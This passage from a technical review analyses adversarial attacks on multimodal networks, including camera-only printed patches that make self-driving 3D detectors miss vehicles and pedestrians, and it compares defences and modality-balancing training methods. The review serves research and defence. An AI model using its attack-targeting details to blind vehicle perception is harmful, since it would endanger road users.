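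A different attack, which steered the network towards the verb and noun of another randomly chosen clip, left enough accuracy to compare the modalities. Verb accuracy was 15.9% when the attack perturbed either the frames or the sound, and 18.8% when it perturbed the flow. Flow was therefore the least effective modality to attack, even though it was the hardest to replace for verbs. This is weak evidence against premise 3, because the differences are small and accuracy after retraining is only an indirect guide to how much the network relies on a modality.

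This kind of failure can occur without joint training. In a second system, Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each modality and averaged the three sets of scores, so no modality could have suppressed another's learning. Attacking any single modality still reduced verb accuracy to 0.4% or less. Averaging offers little protection when scores have no upper limit, because one extremely wrong score can outweigh two moderately right ones.

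The transfer attack, which uses a classifier for a single modality, also cut the full network's verb accuracy to between 0.5% and 1.5%. But Yang, Lin and colleagues built these classifiers on pretrained encoders, apparently the same ones the target used. The result therefore shows that the attacker didn't need to know the fusion layers, but an outsider with independently trained encoders might not do as well.

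The best target can also change with the perturbation budget. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) attacks a network that labels every pixel of an urban scene using a colour camera and a thermal camera. Both inputs are images, so budgets in pixel values are easier to compare here than for sound and video. Performance is the overlap between predicted and true regions, as a percentage of its value on clean images. With an FGSM budget of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the network kept 41.9% of its performance when the colour image was attacked and 54.6% when the thermal image was. With a budget of 40, it kept 35.0% and 34.2%, which made the thermal image the slightly better target.

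Yu and colleagues did not measure reliance, and their attacks may not have found the worst perturbations. The PGD results favoured the colour image as the target at every budget, but at a budget of 10 PGD left 52.8% of performance, more than single-step FGSM did, although it should be at least as strong at the same budget. Differences of a few points between the two cameras are therefore weak evidence of which is more vulnerable.

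### Measuring vulnerability and moving the budget

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues based their 2025 method, VARMAT, on the idea that some modalities are more vulnerable than others. They attacked one modality at a time in HighMMT, a transformer that accepts many kinds of input. On the sentiment dataset CMU-MOSEI, video was the most vulnerable modality.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues showed that the modalities differ in vulnerability, but not whether the most vulnerable one was dominant, because they did not remove any modality to test which one HighMMT relies on. Their result looks like a counterexample to premise 3 because text alone is nearly as accurate as all the modalities together on the related CMU-MOSI dataset, but that does not establish that HighMMT relies mainly on text.

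Their measure of vulnerability, gradient size times feature size, also suggests how to divide a budget. Let x_m be the features of modality m and g_m their gradient. The attacker may perturb x_m by a length of up to λ·w_m·‖x_m‖, where λ sets the overall strength and the weights w_m add up to 1. A straight-line approximation then puts the total increase in the loss at about

λ · Σ w_m · ‖g_m‖ · ‖x_m‖.

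Since the weights enter the sum linearly, the approximation implies that the attacker should spend the whole budget on the most vulnerable modality.

The attack Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested moves the budget much less than this. It divides each modality's vulnerability by the total, then applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.5. If three modalities have 60%, 30% and 10% of the total vulnerability, they receive about 52%, 29% and 19% of the budget. Even if one of the three had all of the vulnerability, it would receive only 79%.

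The gains over an equal split were correspondingly modest. Robustness was measured as the share of examples that a network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. For networks already trained on perturbed examples, moving the budget lowered this score under PGD by 0.6 to 8.1 points on CMU-MOSEI at λ = 0.5. On UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset, it lowered the score by 1.5 to 5.4 points. Concentrating the budget further might have helped the attack more, but the straight-line approximation is less reliable for large perturbations, and λ = 0.5 allows a total perturbation half as long as the features.

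### Defending the most vulnerable modality

VARMAT itself is a defence. It builds on fast adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples perturbed by a single gradient step, and adds a penalty to the loss:

β · Σ ‖g_m‖.

The penalty grows when the loss changes steeply with any modality's features, and the modality with the steepest gradient contributes most. The penalty omits feature size because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its features. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added the penalty to four versions of fast adversarial training and compared it with more narrowly targeted defences. The table shows robustness on CMU-MOSEI when PGD with λ = 0.5 perturbs all the modalities.

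| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb all modalities equally | 55.8% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Perturb only video | 51.9% | 60.0% | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| Move the budget towards vulnerable modalities | 35.5% | 17.5% | 52.1% | 26.6% |
| Penalise only the most vulnerable modality in each epoch | 62.6% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| Penalise all modalities (VARMAT) | 68.5% | 68.6% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

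Training only against attacks on video, the weakest modality of the undefended network, gave worse results than training against attacks on all modalities in three of the four methods. The attacker in this test can still use text and audio, which video-only training leaves unprotected. Penalising only the most vulnerable modality worked better, perhaps because the penalised modality could change from one epoch to the next, but it did worse than VARMAT in every case.

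Training directly on the budget-moving attack gave the worst results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to recent methods reusing perturbations from earlier epochs, which become unsuitable as the budgets change. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the robustness of FGSM-RS also fell by 20 points, and they describe it as the only method that does not reuse earlier information.

VARMAT's benefit varied between datasets. On UR-FUNNY, it raised robustness under the same attack from 40.5% to 56.4% with FGSM-RS and from 41.2% to 59.6% with FGSM-PCO. On AVMNIST, which combines images of digits with spoken digits, the largest improvement under PGD was from 0.4% to 11.1%, with FGSM-EP. That network's accuracy on clean data dropped from 67.7% to 62.2%.

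All of these attacks change features, so they don't test the encoders for weaknesses. The finding that video is the most vulnerable modality on CMU-MOSEI therefore applies to the part of HighMMT that processes the features, and the ranking of modalities could differ for attacks on raw inputs.

In one experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues perturbed the inputs with λ = 0.1. The VARMAT network based on FGSM-RS was robust on only 9.6% of examples, compared with 68.5% under the stronger feature-space attack. The other three versions, including the FGSM-PCO one described earlier, were robust on between 39.3% and 53.7%. The experiment did not include the same networks without the penalty, so it does not show whether VARMAT helped against input attacks. Some of the perturbed inputs may also have had values that could not occur in real data.

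### Similar contributions with unequal sensitivity

Recommender systems are a clearer example of two modalities that contribute about equally but respond very differently to an attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Recommendation via Modality Balancing* (Shang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that rank products for each customer using past purchases, product images and written descriptions. It uses "modality imbalance" to mean that one modality's score falls much more than another's under attack. Most papers use the phrase for uneven learning, so a paper that claims to correct modality imbalance may be addressing either problem.

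Shang and colleagues attacked a recommender called GRCN on baby products sold by Amazon, changing the image and text features by at most 5% of their length. Before the attack, products that customers had chosen scored higher than other products by an average of 0.772 points based on images and 0.656 based on text. The attack reduced these leads to 0.190 and 0.375, a drop of about 75% for images and 43% for text. The leads on clean data indicate how much each modality contributes, although Shang and colleagues did not test reliance by removing a modality from the trained system. They also attacked both modalities at once, so the figures do not measure how well either attack would work alone.

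Shang and colleagues conclude that images are the more sensitive modality for baby products and text for clothing. Part of their evidence comes from recommenders trained with only one of the two, and it is mixed. They measured recall, the share of a customer's chosen products that appear in the top twenty recommendations. For baby products, only three of the five recommenders lost a larger proportion of their recall under attack when trained with images than when trained with text. The contrast was greatest in MMGCN, which lost 94% of its recall with images and 28% with text, although the two versions had performed almost equally well on clean data. In VBPR, the text version lost 74% and the image version 59%. The more sensitive modality therefore depended on the design of the recommender as well as on the products.

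A second modality can also make a system less robust. Adding images to the text version of MMGCN raised its clean recall from 0.0589 to 0.0632 but lowered its recall under attack from 0.0423 to 0.0300.

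## Camera-LiDAR detectors: LiDAR dominates, but the camera can be attacked

The strongest evidence against premise 3 comes from self-driving cars. A 3D object detector takes camera images and a LiDAR point cloud and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a category such as "pedestrian", and a detection score from 0 to 1, which is the network's confidence. LiDAR measures distance directly, while distance has to be estimated from a camera image, and most of these detectors rely mainly on LiDAR. An attacker who alters only the camera image can still make them miss cars and pedestrians.

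### How much 3D detectors rely on LiDAR

Most of the evidence comes from nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a LiDAR sensor. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

*Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (Cha, Joo and colleagues, 2024) compares four trained detectors when one sensor is missing. One of them, MEFormer, is the paper's own design and also learns to detect objects from each sensor separately.

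| Detector | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.685 | 0.604 | 0.002 |
| MetaBEV | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.390 |
| CMT | 0.703 | 0.617 | 0.383 |
| MEFormer | 0.715 | 0.636 | 0.425 |

LiDAR is dominant in all four, but to very different degrees. BEVFusion-MIT detects almost nothing without it, while CMT keeps more than half of its mAP. *LiteFusion* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar collapses for two other detectors. Without LiDAR, TransFusion falls from 0.663 to 0.116, and BEVFusion-PKU, a different design from BEVFusion-MIT, falls from 0.669 to 0.142.

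Part of the collapse may be a reaction to blank input, since these detectors receive zeros in place of LiDAR features, as Ren and colleagues note. CMT trained on cameras alone reaches 0.406, barely more than the joint network's 0.383 without LiDAR, so CMT relies on LiDAR mostly because LiDAR is more informative. For BEVFusion-MIT, *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists 0.333 for the camera-only version, so the images contain useful information that the joint network cannot use without LiDAR.

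A test with mismatched inputs can show which sensor dominates without blanking any features. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) ran this test on AVOD, an older detector that combines one camera image with LiDAR. It paired the image from each of 600 samples with the LiDAR data from each of the others. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes correctly according to the LiDAR data.

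### Why the camera branch learns less

BEVFusion-MIT turns each sensor's data into a top-down map of the scene and merges the two maps. LiDAR points already have positions in space, but the camera branch must estimate how far away each part of the image is, which is hard to learn. The LiDAR branch is therefore likely to reduce the shared error first, leaving the camera encoder with a weak gradient.

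*Fusion4CA* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation: the ordinary training signal guides the camera branch poorly when LiDAR alone is enough for most of the task. To correct this, it adds a second detection head to the camera branch during training. The loss from this head stays high until the camera branch can detect objects on its own, however well the LiDAR branch performs.

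After six epochs, ordinary BEVFusion-MIT had an mAP of 0.647, the same as a fully trained LiDAR-only version. With the extra head it reached 0.687, slightly above the ordinary network's 0.685 after 20 epochs. The ordinary network's result at six epochs resembles the single-modality phase of the linear theory, in which a network learns its second modality late. The comparison isn't exact, because the LiDAR branch may not have finished training by then either.

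Luo and colleagues identify another cause besides the weak training signal. The image features don't line up with the geometry of the scene before the network projects them onto its map. A loss that encourages this alignment raised mAP from 0.647 to 0.670 without the extra head. But Luo and colleagues did not test their networks with a sensor missing, so the higher accuracy doesn't establish that the networks relied less on LiDAR.

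### Attacking only the camera

Cheng and colleagues attacked six fusion detectors through the camera alone, leaving the LiDAR data clean. They used patches, printed patterns that someone could attach to a vehicle or lay on the road, and always aimed to make the detector miss real objects. They assumed the attacker had white-box knowledge of the detector.

They first measured which parts of an image each detector was most sensitive to. Four detectors were sensitive mainly to the objects themselves, while both versions of BEVFusion were sensitive across the whole scene, including the empty road. They therefore tested one patch attached to a target vehicle and another on the road near other objects.

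| Detector | Target's score, clean | Target's score, patch attached | Scene mAP, clean | Scene mAP, patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |

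The attached patch covered about a ninth of the vehicle's rear and lowered the vehicle's mean detection score across the six detectors from 0.728 to 0.156. Cheng and colleagues ignore boxes that score below 0.3, and every detector's average fell below that level. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

The patch on the road affected only the two BEVFusion detectors. It lowered mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 for BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 for BEVFusion-MIT. In their summary, Cheng and colleagues report the BEVFusion-PKU figures as the result of this attack.

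These numbers come from only two driving scenes, one for each kind of patch. Cheng and colleagues designed each patch on the first half of a scene and tested it on the second half, so the target vehicle or junction was the same in both. The experiment shows that the attack can work in a place the attacker has recorded, but it is weaker evidence of how the attack would perform elsewhere.

The road patch seems to harm BEVFusion-MIT more than removing all six cameras does. Removing the cameras lowers mAP by 12% across nuScenes, while the patch lowered it by 38% in the tested scene. The test data differ, but the gap is large and fits the earlier finding that perturbing an input can add false evidence, which removing it cannot do.

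Detectors that rely on LiDAR to a similar degree can differ greatly in their vulnerability to the road patch. TransFusion and BEVFusion-PKU do about equally badly without LiDAR, but the patch had no effect on TransFusion and cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by more than half. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the image encoder. Both BEVFusion detectors use a Swin Transformer, which combines information from distant parts of an image. The detectors that were sensitive mainly around objects use convolutional encoders, which respond more to local detail. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional ResNet50, its sensitivity became more concentrated on objects. They did not report attacking the retrained network, so it is unclear how much protection the change gives.

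They also attacked BEVFormer, which has no LiDAR input. The attached patch lowered the target's score by 90%, compared with an average of 79% for the fusion detectors, so LiDAR gave only slight protection. The road patch had almost no effect on BEVFormer, which was more robust to that attack than two detectors with LiDAR.

### Tests outside the dataset

For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed a road patch designed for BEVFusion-PKU and laid it on a closed road. Three volunteers stood where pedestrians had been in a nuScenes scene. The researchers photographed them with a phone on a tripod and replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames with these photographs, leaving the other images and the LiDAR data unchanged.

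Without the patch, the pedestrians' average detection score was 0.672, almost the same as the 0.673 for the original images. With the patch, it fell to 0.217. In photographs taken at a different time of day, it fell from 0.663 to 0.253. The pattern therefore still worked after being printed and photographed in real light. But the LiDAR data came from the original recording, so the test did not include a LiDAR scan of the volunteers or the patch.

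In a driving simulator, the patch lowered BEVFusion-PKU's performance by between 53% and 66% at each of four times of day. Distance mattered much more than the time of day. In a separate test on nuScenes images, a larger road patch lowered mAP by 59% at nine metres and by less than 1% at ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a more distant patch fills too few pixels. They did not test the attack on a real self-driving car, and a missed detection in some frames would not necessarily cause a collision.

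### The weakest link and attack access

Cheng and colleagues argue that a fusion model is only as secure as its most vulnerable modality. Their reasoning starts from a layer that adds up image features a and LiDAR features b:

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼbⱼ.

If an attack changes the first image feature by Δ, every fused feature cᵢ changes by wᵢ₁Δ. The layer has no step that compares the image with the LiDAR data and rejects the one that looks wrong. A small weight reduces the damage, but a large enough Δ can offset the small weight. The vulnerability indicator expresses the same trade-off.

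This explains why an attack through a less important sensor can succeed, but it doesn't show that the camera is the most vulnerable sensor. Cheng and colleagues didn't run adversarial attacks on LiDAR, so they couldn't compare the two sensors' vulnerability. They only added random noise to the LiDAR data, which confirmed that the detectors lose more accuracy when LiDAR data are degraded than when images are. Their results show that an attacker doesn't have to go through the dominant modality, but they don't test Premise 3, which is that attacking the dominant modality does the most damage for a given budget.

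Some evidence suggests that premise 3 holds inside AVOD's network. Park and colleagues say that attacks on LiDAR alone are easier because the detector relies more on LiDAR. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* also finds that LiDAR is AVOD's more vulnerable input, although this ranking depends on the budgets chosen for the two sensors.

Park and colleagues nevertheless attacked only the image, which they call AVOD's "Achilles' heel", because they considered camera attacks more realistic. With white-box access, small changes to the image made AVOD miss 94% of the vehicles it had detected. A single patch designed to work on any vehicle succeeded 64% of the time, while patches of random noise never did. Making AVOD report a vehicle that wasn't there worked 89% of the time but needed a much larger change to the image. AVOD's reliance on LiDAR may explain why, since the LiDAR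 data contain no trace of the invented vehicle.

The main reason to attack the camera is that its input is easier to manipulate. An attacker can use a printed sheet to change what a camera records. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier attacks on LiDAR needed photodiodes and laser diodes, or specially shaped objects made on an industrial 3D printer.

Besides equipment, an attack may require knowledge of the detector, and LiDAR attacks can require less of it. The camera patches require complete knowledge of the detector, plus recordings of the target object or place. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier black-box attack on fusion detectors that used only LiDAR. An attacker with a printer and the network's parameters would choose the camera, while one with lasers and no access to the network might do better with LiDAR. No study here compares these equipment and knowledge requirements on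 a common scale.

### When the camera is the stronger sensor

Which of the two sensors dominates can depend on the task. A 2D detector draws boxes on the camera image and doesn't have to estimate distance. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* compares four versions of the 2D detector YOLOv4, all trained to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists, on the Waymo driving dataset. The LiDAR input is a depth map, an image in which each pixel gives a distance.

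| Input | mAP on clean data |
|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.322 |
| LiDAR only | 0.238 |
| Both, early fusion | 0.361 |
| Both, late fusion | 0.350 |

The camera is clearly the better sensor here, but these scores come from separately trained networks, so they don't directly measure how much the fused networks rely on each sensor. An attacker can't infer whether a car's cameras or its LiDAR dominate without knowing what the network has to output.

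The fused networks were usually more robust to an attack on one sensor than a network that used only that sensor, and the gain was largest for early fusion under attacks on the full image. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' emphasis on weak links, because a second sensor can preserve some accuracy under attack and still leave enough weakness for a well-designed patch to exploit. The modest difference between BEVFormer and the fusion detectors also suggests this.

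Attacks on LiDAR had little effect on the fused YOLOv4 networks. One possible reason is that these networks rely little on LiDAR. With early fusion on the KITTI dataset, the network was so robust to LiDAR attacks that it seemed to hardly use LiDAR. Another reason is that making the depth map, by projecting the points onto the image and filling the gaps between them, smooths away part of the perturbation. AVOD instead uses a bird's-eye-view map, which preserves the movement of every point. LiDAR's vulnerability therefore depends partly on how engineers convert the points into the network's input.

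### Adversarial training on one sensor

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* finds that defending a network by training it on attacked camera images often backfires. Training on attacks that could alter the full image reduced the early-fusion network's mAP on clean Waymo data from 0.361 to 0.200. The resulting network was also less accurate under image attacks than the original, except when the attacks were so strong that every network did badly. Late fusion gained some robustness, but only against full-image attacks.

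Networks trained against full-image attacks also became much more vulnerable to attacks on LiDAR. Training on LiDAR attacks improved early fusion's resistance to attacks on the full point cloud, but it usually reduced resistance to image attacks. Part of the loss is lower accuracy before any attack, since a network that scores 0.200 on clean data can lose at most another 0.200 under attack. In one example, the trained detector drew a box far larger than the car it contained, which suggests that its predictions had become too conservative to locate objects precisely.

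Restricting the training attacks to the areas around cars caused fewer of these problems. Clean mAP after training on LiDAR attacks was 0.338 with the restriction and 0.301 without it. Training against attacks on both sensors at once also helped slightly, but left the networks less robust than the originals to LiDAR perturbations confined to cars.

Results for AVOD were somewhat better. Training on one sensor slightly improved that sensor's robustness, again at the expense of the other, and training on both made the image much more robust than training on LiDAR alone did. Park and colleagues also found that adversarial training cut success rates against AVOD from 94% to 63% for their attack that hides vehicles and from 89% to 51% for the attack that creates false ones, with some loss of accuracy on clean data. Training on images with simulated fog, snow and other distortions barely helped,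 leaving the rates at 92% and 85%.

An attacker facing a detector hardened in this way would have to reconsider which sensor to attack. If the defender trained it only on image attacks, LiDAR may have become the easier target.

### Dominance by object, distance and direction

Each detector discussed so far has one dominant modality. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) show that this label can hide differences between individual objects. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects.

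| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |

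The LiDAR detector found 71% of trucks, while the camera detector found 49%. The camera detector found slightly more traffic cones, 47% against 44.5%. A large object reflects many laser pulses, while a cone may reflect only a few and still be clearly visible in an image.

LiDAR's advantage also depends on distance and direction. Cao and colleagues take the share of objects that the camera detector finds and subtract the share that the LiDAR detector finds, so a negative result favours LiDAR. The difference is about −0.03 within 10 metres and −0.19 between 30 and 50 metres. It is −0.07 in front of the car and −0.20 behind it, possibly because the rear camera has a wider lens.

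If a system reports an object whenever either detector finds it, completely blinding the camera detector would hide only the objects that it alone had found, which are 8.6% of the total. Blinding the LiDAR detector would hide 22.4%, so LiDAR is the better target overall. For traffic cones, however, blinding the camera detector would hide 16.8% and blinding the LiDAR detector 14.3%. For objects within 10 metres, the two are nearly equal. The overall ranking could therefore mislead an attacker who wants to hide one particular object, because the better target depends on what the object is and how far it will be from the car during the attack.

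This also makes Cheng and colleagues' results a less striking exception. Their road patch worked at distances below about ten metres, where the camera and LiDAR detectors are almost equally good. LiDAR's dominance across a whole dataset comes largely from objects farther away. Distance doesn't explain every result, though. In the simulator, a large attached patch still lowered a vehicle's score by 78% at 15 metres.

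Cao and colleagues' figures are for two separate detectors, and a fused network may not follow the same pattern. The percentages also depend on which detectors they chose. The share of pedestrians found only by the camera fell from 13.7% to 9.5% with one weaker camera detector and 6.4% with another, but stayed above the share for cars. Luo and colleagues' results partly test the pattern in a fused network. Adding cameras to the LiDAR-only version of BEVFusion-MIT raised average precision by 0.063 for traffic cones and 0.036 for trucks, as Cao and colleagues' figures would suggest, but by only 0.016 for pedestrians.

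A category's dependence on the camera also doesn't reliably predict how badly a camera attack affects it. The road patch harmed the detection of trucks more than that of bicycles, although dependence on the camera would predict the opposite, since the camera detector alone found 14.2% of bicycles. Average precision fell by 74% for trucks and 39% for bicycles with BEVFusion-PKU, and by 31% and 22% with BEVFusion-MIT. Both comparisons come from one scene, where each object's distance from the patch could easily matter more than its category.

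Some newer detectors adjust how much they rely on each sensor from moment to moment. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) describes ReliFusion, which scales each sensor's contribution by a confidence score. It learns these scores partly from deliberately corrupted data. If an attack on the camera made the images look corrupted, the network would shift towards LiDAR and the attack would be much less effective. But the mechanism would offer no protection if the altered images still received a high score. Sadeghian and colleagues designed and tested it for sensor malfunctions, such as a LiDAR with a restricted field of view, which, unlike attacks, can't be designed to earn a high confidence score.

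## How balancing methods redistribute learning

Premise 4 is that balancing the modalities during training would remove or move the attacker's target. Some balancing methods scale the gradients that reach each encoder, some add or reweight losses, and others restrict the network's inputs in certain training steps. *Confidence Falls Short* (2026) describes their shared aim as ensuring that the network sufficiently exploits each modality. None of the methods below trains on adversarial inputs or penalises sensitivity to them.

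### Scaling the encoders' gradients

Peng and colleagues introduced on-the-fly gradient modulation with generalization enhancement (OGM-GE) in 2022. It slows whichever encoder is ahead. For the trumpet network, one training step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of clips through the network and split the class scores into a sound part and a frame part, each with half of the constant b.
2. Apply the softmax function to each part and record the probability it gives to the right class. Suppose this averages 0.6 for sound and 0.3 for the frame. The ratio ρ of sound to frame is then 2.
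3. Because ρ is above 1, compute k = 1 − tanh(αρ), where α sets the strength of the method. With α = 0.5, k = 1 − tanh(1) ≈ 0.24.
4. Multiply the sound encoder's gradient by k and leave the frame encoder's gradient at full size.
5. Add random noise to both encoders' gradients, with the same covariance as the batch gradient, and update the weights.

At a learning rate of 0.001, a sound-encoder weight with a gradient of 0.5 would normally move by 0.0005, but here it moves by about 0.00012, plus the noise. Peng and colleagues add noise because random variation between batches tends to help a network generalise, and shrinking the gradient shrinks that variation too. After step 5, the variation in the sound encoder's gradient is about its normal size again, but the average gradient is only a quarter of its normal size.

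OGM-GE changes neither the loss nor the updates to the final layer. The weights for sound in that layer, which determine sound's fusion weight, are therefore still updated at the full rate.

In 2024, Wei, Hu and colleagues replaced the formula in step 3 with k = 1 − α·tanh(ρ − 1), which gives k of about 0.62 with the same numbers. The original formula cuts the gradient by almost half as soon as ρ passes 1, and nearly stops the encoder from learning when ρ is large. The newer formula starts at k = 1 and never falls below 1 − α, so the same α gives a much gentler correction.

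Slowing the stronger encoder works better than speeding up the weaker one. On the emotion dataset CREMA-D, Wei, Hu and colleagues raised accuracy from 66.9% to 74.6% by slowing the stronger encoder, but only to 67.2% by enlarging the weaker one's gradient. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *PMR*, also gained little from enlarging the weaker encoder's gradient. They compared the gradient each encoder received from the joint loss with the one its own predictions would have produced. The angle between the two grew during training, and enlarging a gradient helps less if it points in a poor direction.

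Vo and colleagues blame the measurement instead. The ratio ρ comes from the joint network's own outputs, which the dominant modality has already shaped. Their probe-guided method, from 2026, attaches a small linear classifier, or probe, to each encoder's features. The probes learn from the features but send no gradient back. Every 20 steps, each probe trains on half of a batch and is scored on the other half, which gives a running accuracy P for each modality. The method then multiplies modality m's encoder gradient by

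1 + α · (P_max − P_m) / (P_max − P_min + ε),

with an upper limit of 2 and some smoothing over time. The constant ε only prevents division by zero.

Vo and colleagues say the boost fades as the modalities become balanced. With two modalities, however, the fraction is close to 1 for the weaker one unless the gap in probe accuracy is about as small as ε. Probe accuracies of 60% and 59% therefore produce nearly the same boost as 60% and 30%.

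Boosting was not effective by itself, even with better measurement. On CREMA-D, joint training reached 61.6%, the probe-guided boost 62.7%, OGM-GE 69.1%, and the boost combined with OGM-GE 71.5%. The boost's gain of 1.1 points over joint training is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.65 across its five runs. Adding the boost to OGM-GE gained 2.4 points over OGM-GE alone, and 1.6 points in a larger comparison with 15 runs per method.

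All balancing methods that scale gradients also depend on the optimiser. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels much of the scaling. Peng and colleagues gained 10.2 points on CREMA-D with plain gradient descent and 4.9 with Adam.

### Adding and reweighting losses

Gradient Blending, the 2020 method by Wang, Tran and Feiszli, gives each modality its own classifier and loss alongside the joint one, and trains on a weighted sum of all the losses. A loss gets less weight if its branch overfits quickly, meaning that the gap between training and validation loss widens while the validation loss hardly improves. Because the frame encoder has its own loss, it still receives a large error on clips that the sound encoder already classifies correctly. Gradient Blending doesn't limit the size of any encoder's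 features or weights. In tests by Wei, Hu and colleagues, it took 1.5 times as long as joint training, and Wu and colleagues warn that its validation estimates can be unstable on small datasets.

Prototypical Modal Rebalance (PMR), by Fan and colleagues, adds a loss but no classifier. For each modality, it averages the features of each class to get a prototype, such as the typical sound features of a trumpet. It classifies a clip by how close its features are to each prototype, and penalises the slower encoder when the clip is not clearly closest to the right one. The penalty's weight depends on the ratio of the two modalities' average probabilities for the right class. The weight is 0.4 times a fixed constant at a ratio of 1.4, and the full constant at ratios of 2 or more. In the first few epochs, PMR also encourages less certain predictions from the faster modality, which slows its learning.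 PMR leaves the joint loss and the fusion layers unchanged.

BalGrad, by Kwon and colleagues, trains an image classifier and a text classifier alongside the joint one and adds a loss for disagreement between the image and text predictions. The modality with the higher classification loss gets more of the weight, so its predictions move more towards the other's. If the classification losses are 1.5 for text and 0.5 for images, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

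BalGrad then checks whether the joint classification gradient g works against the gradient h of the disagreement loss. If g·h is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h,

which removes the part of g that opposes h. For g = (3, −1) and h = (0, 2), the result is (3, 0).

Kwon and colleagues also tested their networks with one modality missing, so their results show how much reliance on each modality changed. The last two columns below give, for each modality, the points lost when that modality is removed.

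| Dataset | Training | Score with both | Lost without images | Lost without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | Joint | 76.0 | 63.0 | 12.5 |
| | OGM-GE | 77.4 | 63.6 | 16.0 |
| | BalGrad | 80.3 | 54.8 | 15.3 |
| Hateful Memes | Joint | 65.1 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| | OGM-GE | 66.7 | −0.1 | 9.5 |
| | BalGrad | 67.4 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| MM-IMDb | Joint | 44.1 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| | OGM-GE | 42.2 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
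| | BalGrad | 43.2 | 24.4 | 25.7 |

On Food-101, BalGrad made reliance somewhat more equal, but images remained dominant by a wide margin. On Hateful Memes, text remained dominant under all three kinds of training. On MM-IMDb, the jointly trained model relied on both modalities about equally, but OGM-GE made text clearly dominant and lowered the overall score. A defender who applies a balancing method without first measuring reliance could therefore create a dominant modality.

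### Restricting what the network sees

The algorithm by Wu and colleagues changes the forward pass in some training steps. After one ordinary epoch, the algorithm compares how fast the network is learning from each modality. If the difference exceeds a set tolerance, it takes five re-balancing steps. To speed up learning from RGB video, for example, these steps replace the scaling factors that the fusion modules give the RGB branch with their recent averages. The branch then gets no information from the depth video about the current clip and has to learn from its own input. The loss is unchanged, and at test time the fusion modules work normally.

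Wu and colleagues also tried a random version, which chooses between ordinary steps and re-balancing steps for either modality without measuring anything. The table shows the results for hand gestures. Networks in the last column started from encoders pretrained on Kinetics.

| Training | Size of the mean imbalance | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0.4 | 79.8% | 83.2% |
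| Guided by learning speed | about 0.3 | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Random | about 0.1 | 79.9% | 82.6% |

The guided algorithm barely changed the imbalance but had the best accuracy, by a small margin. The random algorithm removed most of the imbalance, with almost no gain in accuracy. On ModelNet40, where the mean imbalance was only 0.1 before balancing, both algorithms brought it close to zero and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 91.4%.

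A simpler way to restrict the input is to drop the dominant modality's features at random. Wei, Hu and colleagues drop them with a probability that rises with the ratio ρ, so the network sometimes has to predict from the other modality alone. This method reached 75.1% on CREMA-D, slightly more than their gradient scaling did.

*Rebalanced Multimodal Learning with Data-aware Unimodal Sampling* (Jiang, Chi and colleagues, 2025) changes how many examples of each modality the network sees per step. In the simpler version, the dominant modality starts with half as many examples as the other and reaches an equal number by the end of training. In the full version, a small network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the numbers based on how confidently each modality predicts the right class. Both versions leave the encoder gradients and loss weights of the underlying training method unchanged.

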